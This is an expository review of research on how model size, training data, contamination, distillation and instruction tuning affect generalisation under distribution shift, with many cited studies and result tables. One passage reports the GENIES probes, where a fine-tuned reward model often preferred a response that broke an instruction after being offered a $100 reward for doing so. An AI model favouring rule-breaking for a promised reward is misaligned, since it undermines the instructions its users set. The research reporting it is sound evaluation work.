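The largest study of the question, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023), compared 100 computer vision models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. Most were pre-trained on versions of ImageNet containing 1.4 million to 14 million images. The researchers fine-tuned each model on several kinds of picture and tested it on another. With the PACS dataset, for example, they trained models on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then tested how well they labelled paintings. They chose training settings by in-distribution accuracy alone, since a real user would not have labels for the shifted data.

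Larger models did better under shift in almost every family of designs. On PACS, error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Pretraining the same design on more images also reduced error. The table gives accuracy on shifted inputs for three sizes of ResNet, an older design, and for one newer network, ConvNeXt-small.

| Dataset and shifted test | ResNet-50 (26M) | ResNet-101 (45M) | ResNet-152 (60M) | ConvNeXt-small (50M) |
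|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, paintings | 82.8% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| OfficeHome, art | 60.5% | 64.9% | 65.4% | 76.2% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 57.0% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 68.4% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 73.9% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 79.6% |

On PACS, the largest ResNet scored 6.4 points higher than the smallest under shift, although both scored 96.5% in-distribution, so size brought a benefit that in-distribution accuracy did not predict. On DomainNet, the larger network gained 2.9 points under shift and 3.3 points in-distribution, so it may simply have been better at the task. On VLCS, where all the domains are ordinary photographs, the larger ResNets gained nothing.

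Design mattered more than size over this range. ConvNeXt-small has fewer parameters than ResNet-152 but beat it on all four tests by 3 to 11 points. The VGG networks, an even older design, have more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-152 but did not follow the general trend.

Naganuma and colleagues also show how much a user can gain by choosing a better pretrained model. In earlier work, the best training method designed for shifted data raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. The best large model was more accurate than ResNet-50 trained with the best such method, by 23 points on OfficeHome and 18 on DomainNet. But the large model was a vision transformer, which is a different design, and it had about 12 times as many parameters and was pretrained on about ten times as many images, so the gains can't be credited to size alone.

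### When a larger network gains nothing

Two years later, another study tried the same three sizes of ResNet and found almost no benefit. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared two ways of training a classifier. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(label | input), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(input | label), a model of what inputs with each label look like, and picks the label that maximises

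p(input | label) × p(label)

A generative text classifier runs a language model once per label and picks the label that makes the whole text most probable. A discriminative classifier is trained only to predict the label, so it can satisfy its objective with a shortcut alone. The generative objective rewards modelling everything in the input, so training continues to improve the other features after the model has learned the shortcut.

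One of the tests was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, scored 88.8% in-distribution but 32.2% on the worst combination of bird and background, while the generative classifier scored 96.8% and 79.4%. The generative model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million, so the difference in size could also have explained the gap in scores.

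Li and colleagues therefore trained all three ResNets with a range of settings. The larger ones did no better on Waterbirds or on Camelyon17's tissue images. On FMoW's satellite pictures, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but moving to ResNet-152 didn't help further. These ResNets span only a 2.4-fold increase in size and are all far smaller than 395 million parameters. The text experiment is a cleaner control. On CivilComments, two models with the same architecture and parameter count scored 35.7% and 61.4% on the worst group of comments. They differed only in that the first learned p(label | input) and the second, a generative model, learned p(input | label). The generative model had lower in-distribution accuracy, 79.8% compared with 91.4%.

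Generative classifiers sometimes benefited from size. Larger ones were clearly more accurate on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-distribution and under shift. On Camelyon17, however, a generative model did significantly worse on data from a new hospital than one less than a fifth of its size, probably because the larger model overfitted the limited training data.

Pretraining is the most likely reason that the same ResNets gained from size on PACS but not on Waterbirds. Naganuma and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and a larger network can bring more of that knowledge to a new task. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch, so their larger networks could learn only from the task's own data, including its shortcut. The Camelyon17 results fit this explanation, since larger pretrained networks tended to do better and larger networks trained from scratch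 did not. But the two studies held out different hospitals, and neither varied size both with and without pretraining, so this remains an inference.

### Language models at several sizes

In an early study of text, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned encoders on one source and tested them on another. They found little benefit from size, as larger versions of BERT and ALBERT lost as much accuracy as smaller ones. After training on short film reviews by experts, BERT Base fell from 91.9% to 87.5% on longer reviews by the public, and BERT Large fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. BERT Large was still 0.8 points more accurate on the shifted reviews, so a user would prefer it, even though it was no more robust when robustness is measured by the loss of accuracy. On one test of sentence similarity, BERT Large did worse than BERT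 Base, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.64 compared with 0.70.

Oh and Gobet ran a more recent and better controlled test. They fine-tuned language models to predict which option a person would choose in a psychology experiment, using 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They tested the models on new participants in the same experiments and on 18 other experiments. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. The table shows how much better a model ten times larger scored.

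| Model family | Same experiments, new people | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3, after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3, after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning almost erased the larger models' advantage on familiar experiments but left most of it on new ones. After fine-tuning, the eight models in these two families, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, gave the actual choice a typical probability of 58% to 60% on familiar experiments and 36% to 45% on new ones. Most of the benefit of size on new experiments was there before fine-tuning, so it came from pretraining. The classification studies showed the same pattern, with small fine-tuned models often doing better in-distribution and prompted large models doing better on new material.

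Part of the contrast may come from a ceiling. People's choices are partly random, so if even the small fine-tuned models predict the familiar experiments about as well as possible, a larger model has no room to improve. Oh and Gobet raise this possibility. It would explain the narrow range on familiar experiments, but the larger models' advantage on new ones would still be real.

The results are less regular in the natural language inference experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, which measured accuracy after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing would score 50% in every case.

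| Test | OPT 2.7B | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 94.2% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 78.6% | 86.0% | 70.7% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| ANLI | 50.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| HANS | 51.4% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 50.6% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 54.8% | 69.6% |

OPT gained 7 points on MNLI and HANS when its size increased elevenfold, but nothing on PAWS. OLMo 2 7B beat OPT 30B on PAWS by 15 points, even though it is less than a quarter of the size and did worse in-distribution. OLMo 2 is the newer family, and the difference between families was larger here than the effect of size within OPT. OLMo 2 13B did worse than OLMo 2 7B even on SNLI, which suggests that fine-tuning on so few examples went badly and that shift was not the main problem.

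Other comparisons mostly favour larger models, with exceptions. In *DACTYL* (2025), larger detectors of machine-written text scored higher on average on a shifted test. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters scored lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on Italian medical datasets they were not trained on, though Qwen3 also had four worked examples in its prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the smaller of two related safety classifiers sometimes does better.

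Beyond a certain size, the choice of model family can matter as much as the number of parameters. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) gives average zero-shot accuracy for ten open-weight models on seven sets of decisions. Gemma 4 12B scored 87.8%, above Qwen3.5-27B at 86.5% and only 0.6 points below Gemma 4 31B. Two Qwen mixture-of-experts models with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 86.9% and 86.7%. A model can therefore do about as well as a dense 27-billion-parameter model with about a ninth as many active parameters. It is unclear how far these decisions differ from the models' pretraining data, so the results are evidence about accuracy more than about how models handle shifted inputs.

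Among smaller models, size does not determine the ranking either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests, and five of the top six had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tied with Llama-3.1-8B, but the two differ in more than size because the Llama model had no instruction tuning.

Size also seems to do little to prevent a model from learning shortcuts in fine-tuning. The Tülu 3 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share the same fine-tuning data, which contains accidental correlations. For instance, requests with the phrase "Write a Python function" tend to have answers that start directly with code. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that the smallest model followed such cues most consistently, but that all three had clearly learned them. Although these cues affect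 the style of an answer rather than a classifier's labels, the models learned them across a 50-fold range of sizes, which is much wider than the range in the ResNet experiments.

### Size and the closed models' lead

Outsiders cannot run the same kind of test on closed models, because most developers do not publish parameter counts. The estimates for GPT-4 that Yu and colleagues cite differ by a factor of eight. Product names are a poor substitute for parameter counts. The label "mini" does not specify a size, and GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5 on the French tasks in COLE.

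We know more about open-weight models, and some are now very large. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. When Amazon released it in December 2026, it scored 323 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. A trillion parameters is therefore not enough to match the best closed models. Claude may be even larger, so size could still be part of the explanation.

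Comparing models from different years is more informative. If the highest estimate for GPT-4 is right, it had 1.76 trillion parameters in 2023, about 60% more than Ergo, yet Ergo performs about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026. Developers have evidently found ways to improve models other than making them larger, and these could also explain differences between closed and open-weight models of the same date.

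Size is a better explanation for the wide leads over small models. When GPT-5 beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at marking essays under new rubrics, it probably had many times more parameters, and Oh and Gobet's results suggest that such a gap matters most on new tasks. For the narrower lead over models like Ergo, training compute may matter more than total parameters. A closed model with the same total could have used more compute by activating more parameters for each token or training on far more tokens, and outsiders could not distinguish either case from a model with more total parameters.

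## What training data contributes

A closed model may also handle unfamiliar inputs better because its developer trained it on different data. The clearest evidence of data's effect comes from image models, since researchers can afford to train these from scratch many times and change only the data. Much of this work is about CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that kept more of its accuracy under distribution shift than earlier image models did.

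### Five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness

CLIP learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. It turns a picture I into a vector f(I) and a text T into a vector g(T), then measures how well the two match by their cosine similarity:

similarity(I, T) = f(I)·g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ × ‖g(T)‖)

Training raises CLIP's similarity score for a picture and its own caption, relative to the picture's scores with other captions. Researchers call this a contrastive objective. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the closest text. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a test set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, while CLIP loses about 6.

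Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, language in training, language in prompts, and the contrastive objective. They compared models by effective robustness, with accuracy on ImageNet as the baseline.

They ruled out the number of training images as the explanation by citing Taori, Miller and their colleagues, who found that adding data from the same source moved models along the accuracy line but not off it.

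To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained the same image network on these pictures, either with the captions and CLIP's objective or with ordinary class labels. On most shifted tests, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to shifted accuracy, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Adding OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

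A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that does make CLIP more robust. The researchers took a network trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so language added very little.

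Prompts did not explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompt wordings and class names, some combinations increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. Suppose a model on the illustrative line from earlier, with 90% accuracy on the original data and 73% on the shifted data, guessed at random among a thousand classes on half of its inputs. Its accuracy would fall to about 45% and 36%. The line predicts only 23% on the shifted data for such a model, so its effective robustness would rise by 13 points even though it was less accurate on both datasets.

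Finally, models trained with contrastive objectives on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. That left the training distribution as the remaining explanation. Fang and colleagues credit its diversity, although they did not vary diversity separately from the other differences between YFCC and ImageNet.

### Adding a second source

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether diversity itself makes models robust, in which case training on two sources should beat training on either one. It used CLIP models trained on six web sources of 5 million to 15 million captioned pictures each. No source was best under every shift. Pictures from the stock-image site Shutterstock gave the most robust models on sketches, while pictures from Reddit did best on ObjectNet, which has everyday objects in odd positions and settings.

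The researchers then combined 7.5 million pictures from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, a large collection from web pages. The resulting models had an effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pictures from YFCC alone and that of models trained on 15 million from LAION alone. Using all 30 million pictures gave the same intermediate robustness, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Mixing therefore diluted the benefit of the best source for any particular shift, though a mixture may still suit a user who doesn't know which shift to expect.

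Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and later work has narrowed what they established about language and size. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines how strongly a model's accuracy on a class depends on how common that class is in training. More descriptive captions and larger datasets both weakened this dependence and raised accuracy. The dependence is a different property from effective robustness, so the results do not contradict those of Fang and colleagues. It matters when label frequencies shift and a class that was rare in training becomes common.

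### General features or familiar pictures

Broad training data might teach a model features that carry over to new kinds of picture, or it might include the kinds of picture used in the test. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but they are common on the web.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test had near-duplicates in a LAION collection of about 400 million pictures, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION and 35% of those with no close match there.

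To measure how much these matches mattered, the researchers found the ImageNet training picture closest to each test sketch and deleted every LAION picture that was even closer to that sketch. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million training pictures. CLIP retrained on the remaining pictures scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

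That result seemed to favour general features, but the deletions had left many drawings of other subjects in the training data. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that at least 6.4% of the pictures in one of their pruned collections were still "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They trained a classifier to recognise style, used it to extract 57 million natural pictures, and trained CLIP on those alone. They also cleaned the test sets so that each contained only one style.

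| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures, an estimated 8–14% of them renditions | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none, while accuracy on natural pictures hardly changed. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. The researchers say this directly challenges their earlier conclusion.

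The two experiments are compatible if CLIP can combine things it learned separately. In the first, it could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from sketches of other things. In the second, it saw no sketches at all. The 2023 paper suggests this explanation but doesn't test it. Photographs still taught CLIP something useful about drawings, since its 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

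If text works in the same way, removing copies of test items from a language model's pretraining data would preserve most of the benefit of familiarity with similar text. The model could still have seen millions of product reviews or customer complaints like the ones in the test.

### Pictures that pretraining had not matched to their labels

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training a pretrained model further on a specific task. They used five datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which a model learns from several kinds of picture and then labels another kind. All the models started from a version of CLIP trained on LAION.

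Before fine-tuning, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each test picture and its correct label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They call this alignment. They removed pictures with very low alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and pictures with very high alignment, which often contained the label as text. They then split the rest at an alignment of 0.21. The table gives average accuracy on the two parts.

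| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, which keeps the model close to CLIP | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with averaged weights, a combination of older methods | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

No method that had to generalise to a new domain averaged more than 57.2% accuracy on the poorly aligned pictures. Alignment predicted accuracy much better than similarity to the closest pretraining picture did. The model must therefore have learned to connect similar pictures with the right label, not just have seen them in its training data.

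Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what CLIP had already learned and learn few general features from the new data. The figures support a milder version of this claim. CLIPood improved on the original CLIP by 9 points on the poorly aligned pictures and by 6 on the others, so fine-tuning did help. The poorly aligned pictures are also harder in general, since even models trained on the test domain did worse on them. CLIPood was 19 points behind those models on the poorly aligned pictures and 6 points behind on the others, but the two gaps are proportionally closer on the logit scale, at 0.9 and 0.6.

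The wildlife-camera pictures are stronger evidence for their view. On the poorly aligned ones, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while a model also trained on pictures from the test domain scored 83.2%. These pictures were clearly learnable, though the second model may have benefited from training on the background at each camera.

### How contamination can pass for generalisation

Contamination (test items or copies of them in the training data) can inflate a score. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a test's questions, and 30% of the questions, chosen at random, were in its training data with their answers. If it remembers all of those answers, it will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. Anyone who assumes the questions were new will overestimate the model's ability by 12 points.

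Overlap of this size occurs in practice. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of DCLM-baseline, a public pretraining collection, for items from common multiple-choice tests. The search flagged 27.7% of MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. It flagged none of GPQA in DCLM-baseline and less than 1% of it in web pages collected in January 2025.

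Training on test items also raises scores with little data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on about 13,700 examples, including three copies of six whole benchmarks. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Using 1.2 million clean examples instead of 15,000 raised the average by 18.7 points to 61.2%, and the contaminated set achieved more than half of that gain with about 1% of the data.

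Training data can contain semantic duplicates of test items, which pose the same underlying problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data and found semantic duplicates of every problem in the programming test MBPP. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicated any given MBPP problem.

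They then measured the effect on MuSR, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about short stories that had no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They wrote four reworded versions of each of 125 questions and mixed them into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, matching the rate they had estimated for MBPP. On 125 other MuSR questions, three models fine-tuned on this mixture scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the same models fine-tuned on clean data.

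The models had never seen those other questions, so they did generalise, but only narrowly. Olmo 3 did no better on True Detective, a related test, though this is weak evidence because it was already scoring near chance there. Qwen3, another of the three models, improved modestly. The total amount of reworded material was also large, with rewordings of a single benchmark making up 5% of the fine-tuning data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap appeared because the model trained on clean data got worse late in training.

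A lead on a private test may partly reflect more training on that type of problem. The 125 other questions were in effect a private test, and training on similar items still raised scores on them.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their own concern: developers may aim to include every common task in the training data. For a bank that sorts customers' messages, a model that has seen thousands of similar messages is as useful as one that reasons about them from scratch, as long as the messages don't change.

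An older comparison shows no sign that contamination favours either closed or open-weight models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF*, a test like MMLU, using questions from other websites. They reworded the questions and kept 10,000 of them private. GPT-4o dropped from 88.0% on MMLU to 73.4% on the new test, and Llama 3.3 70B from 86.3% to 68.8%. On average, the five closed models lost 14.8 points and the largest open-weight models lost 15.6. Contamination alone did not cause these losses, because the researchers also chose harder questions and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices".

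### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Developers without a closed model's training data can still distil the model by training a student model on its outputs. It is still unclear whether the student also acquires the closed model's ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and factual questions, the models did no better than before fine-tuning and sometimes did worse.

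Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in Natural Questions, a factual test, and trained student models on them. The students' accuracy on that test came close to ChatGPT's. Student models improved on the kinds of input that the imitation data covered. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

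These student models were small and were trained on at most 150 million tokens, but developers now use distillation much more widely, including to train models that write out their reasoning. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher's main score but lose robustness or calibration.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, studied this loss directly in language inference, sentiment, question answering and name recognition. Standard distillation minimises

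loss = (1 − λ) × CE(label, student) + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The first term penalises the student for giving the correct label a low probability. The second is zero only when the student gives every label the same probability as the teacher does. λ sets the balance between them. Both terms cover only the examples used for distillation. If every review in those examples that contains the word "gripping" is positive, a student can use that word alone to match a teacher that relies on more than that word, and the two will disagree only on other data.

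Kannangara and Dutta report that the gap between teacher and student was substantially larger on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data. Harder items alone could widen the gap, but they also showed that changing the distillation method avoided some of the loss. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each training example, trained the student on the paraphrases too, and gave less weight to the teacher's answers on examples where paraphrasing changed them. Compared with standard distillation, this raised accuracy under shift by 4.3 points on inference and 14.9 on question answering, while in-distribution results stayed competitive.

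These experiments used DeBERTa and Qwen models, so they don't measure what an open-weight developer loses by distilling from a closed model. *aiXamine* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a loss in open-weight models distilled in the style of DeepSeek R1. These models learn to imitate text written by a teacher model, but skip a second stage in which the teacher corrects text they wrote themselves. In theory, this makes them overconfident, so small changes to an input can flip their answers. But distillation can also help with new tasks, as it did when Llama learned from GPT-4.1's ratings in Kumar and colleagues' essay-marking study.

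### What is known about closed developers' data

Closed developers have disclosed some of their procedures but little of their data. OpenAI reported that CLIP's training set contained 400 million pairs but kept the set private, so Fang and colleagues had to use public substitutes. Developers have also described how they filter out test items. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filter that Anthropic documented for Claude Opus 4.5 and ran it on the semantic duplicates of test items they had found in Olmo's data. It removed 0.8% of the duplicates from one programming test and 0.04% from another. Filters from other developers, including the open Olmo project, also missed more than 90%. Such filters therefore let reworded items through, though these results don't show how many of those items are in Claude's training data.

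Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the data needed for progress are becoming more private as developers move from programming, where public examples are plentiful, to fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. A few leading American labs pay very large sums for new datasets and training environments. An environment is a task in a simulated setting, often with an automatic check on whether the model succeeded. Labs behind the leaders, many of them Chinese, later buy the same material at a steep discount. Lambert thinks that people who attribute Chinese models' progress mainly to distillation overlook these purchases.

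If this account is right, it could explain why open-weight models lag closed ones by several months, even if both generalise equally well. For example, a closed developer might buy thousands of accounting tasks in January and an open-weight developer might buy them in July. A private accounting test in April would then resemble the closed model's training data but not the open-weight model's. The closed model would seem to generalise better, and its lead would shrink after July.

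User feedback might have a similar effect. A developer with a popular service can see which requests its model handles badly and add similar ones to its training data, which makes the data more like what users ask. Outsiders cannot test how much this helps, because they cannot retrain a closed model without the feedback.

Outsiders can check a prediction that follows from Lambert's account. He expects Chinese labs to keep up on any test that someone can turn into a training environment, or closely imitate with one, and open-weight models to struggle in the newer specialised fields. If closed models instead had a general advantage in handling unfamiliar inputs, it would persist on new kinds of test even after both sides had bought the same training tasks.

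## Instruction tuning and classifying by a stated rule

Developers cannot collect training examples for every task a user might think of. Instruction tuning is meant to let a model do a new task from a description alone. For a classifier, the description defines each label. A model that followed these definitions could handle a change in a label's meaning without new labelled examples.

### How the training works

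Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) describe instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, using a model called FLAN. They took 62 existing text datasets and wrote ten templates for each to turn its items into plain-language requests. An inference item might become "The actor paid the doctor. Does it follow that the doctor paid the actor?", followed by the permitted answers. The model was trained to give the correct answer. A few templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment.

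The list of permitted answers matters because a model can express one label in many ways. If it spreads its probability over "yes", "correct" and "it does", the word "yes" alone may be less probable than "no", even though the positive answers together are more probable.

Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task and held out a whole group for each test. Holding out single datasets would have made the test too easy, because a model tuned on SNLI, for example, has already been trained on the same task as MNLI. When they tested natural language inference, they also removed the paraphrase datasets from the tuning data, because judging whether two sentences mean the same is a similar skill. The pretraining data may still have contained similar items.

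### Early results, 2021 to 2024

The first instruction-tuning experiments are dated, because their models were far weaker than current ones and developers now instruction-tune almost every general-purpose model they release. But the researchers controlled the tuning data, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. FLAN used whichever prompt template had worked best on development data. On ten datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. Instruction tuning helped less on tasks that already resembled pretraining. FLAN beat its untuned base model on only three of seven common-sense and pronoun tasks, many of which were posed as unfinished sentences.

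Wei and colleagues tested the effect of variety by holding out three groups and adding the other seven to the tuning data one at a time. Average performance on the held-out groups rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising when the seventh group was added.

They also tuned models of five sizes. Tuning improved performance on new tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but reduced it at 8 billion and below. They suggest that learning the tuning tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity. *The Flan Collection* (2023) shows that this threshold does not hold for all models. In its experiments, T5 models, some with under a billion parameters, were tuned on up to about 1,800 tasks. Performance on held-out tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of tuning tasks, and only the smallest model's performance peaked before all the tasks were included.

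Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The instructions define each task in an average of about 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN, and usually include right and wrong answers. The researchers held out 12 task types for testing and removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. On 119 unseen English tasks, their 11-billion-parameter tuned model, Tk-Instruct, beat OpenAI's closed 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. But Tk-Instruct had an advantage because its training tasks used the same layout as the test tasks.

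These collections vary many things at once. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used an artificial task to isolate the number of instructions. Each instruction is to replace the first occurrence of one string of letters with another. For example, applying "replace ab with k" to "cabab" gives "ckab". They trained small models from scratch on a million examples in total and varied how many different instructions those examples covered.

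Models trained on 1,000 or more instructions could always follow new ones, even with only a handful of examples per instruction, whereas models trained on fewer than 300 never could, even with more than 3,000 examples per instruction. Performance rose abruptly at around 400 instructions. Models trained only on one restricted pattern, such as strings of repeated letters, scored zero on less restricted strings, but training on three different patterns together let them generalise. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from variety when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a harder version of the task with encrypted words. The threshold of 400 is specific to this task and does not show how many instructions a real classifier needs.

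### Learning the format instead of the instruction

A model can improve on new tasks without understanding their descriptions. If it used to answer "I liked this film too" when asked for "positive" or "negative", just learning to choose one of the two words would raise its score from zero to about 50%.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much of the gain comes from this. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. In one version, they cut each classification task's definition down to the list of possible labels. This version did almost as well on new tasks as a model tuned with the full definitions.

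They then compared the tuned model with random guessing among the permitted labels. Before tuning, only 27% of the model's answers were valid labels, and about 13% were correct. After tuning on one example per task, 97% were valid and 43% were correct, about the same as random guessing, which scored 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model got 52% right, so it had learned more than the format, but random guessing among the permitted labels would have produced most of the improvement.

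This also changes how to interpret FLAN's results. Wei and colleagues found that tuning without instructions worked much worse, but their comparison did not separate the effect of telling the model what the task means from the effect of telling it what form the answer should take.

Kung and Peng tested no closed models and no model with more than 7 billion parameters. Their results for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on instructions and answers from an OpenAI model, already look a little different. When they replaced the full definitions with the short ones at test time, Alpaca's accuracy on classification fell by only 3 points, but its score on writing tasks fell by almost 10.

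### Good judgement that fails under a probe

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied the same doubt about reward models. A reward model is a classifier that picks which of two responses better follows an instruction, and developers use its choices to train chatbots. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight LLaMA-30B on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, for 69 such pairs.

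Some of the shifts were extreme. After training only on Python programming, the model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other shifts tested for a particular mistake. In one, the instruction sets a simple task and forbids writing the answer in capitals, but mentions a $100 reward for doing so anyway. The model often preferred the response in capitals. It also tended to prefer accurate answers when the instruction was to give wrong ones.

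Both results can be partly explained by a rule that needs no training, which is to pick whichever response is more predictable to the base model, usually the one more like ordinary web text. The fine-tuned model agreed with this rule on 70% of test items, slightly more than the 66% it got right. A sensible answer to a history question is also the more predictable one, so the 84% does not show that the model was judging whether responses followed instructions. Between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probes.

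To find out whether a classifier follows a stated rule, testers therefore need rules that conflict with what the model would do anyway.

### When the rule is part of the input

Content moderation is a source of such rules, because sites differ in what they allow. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of rules for each of four settings, and each set permits anything it does not list. The rules for live esports chat forbid insults about gender, hatred based on religion or sexual orientation, and discrimination over disability, while those for shopping reviews forbid all insults.

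Take the post "Whoever designed this is an idiot". It is an insult, but not about gender, so the esports chat allows it and the shopping site bans it. If the post mocked the designer for being a woman, both would ban it. The correct label is a function of two inputs:

label = f(post, policy)

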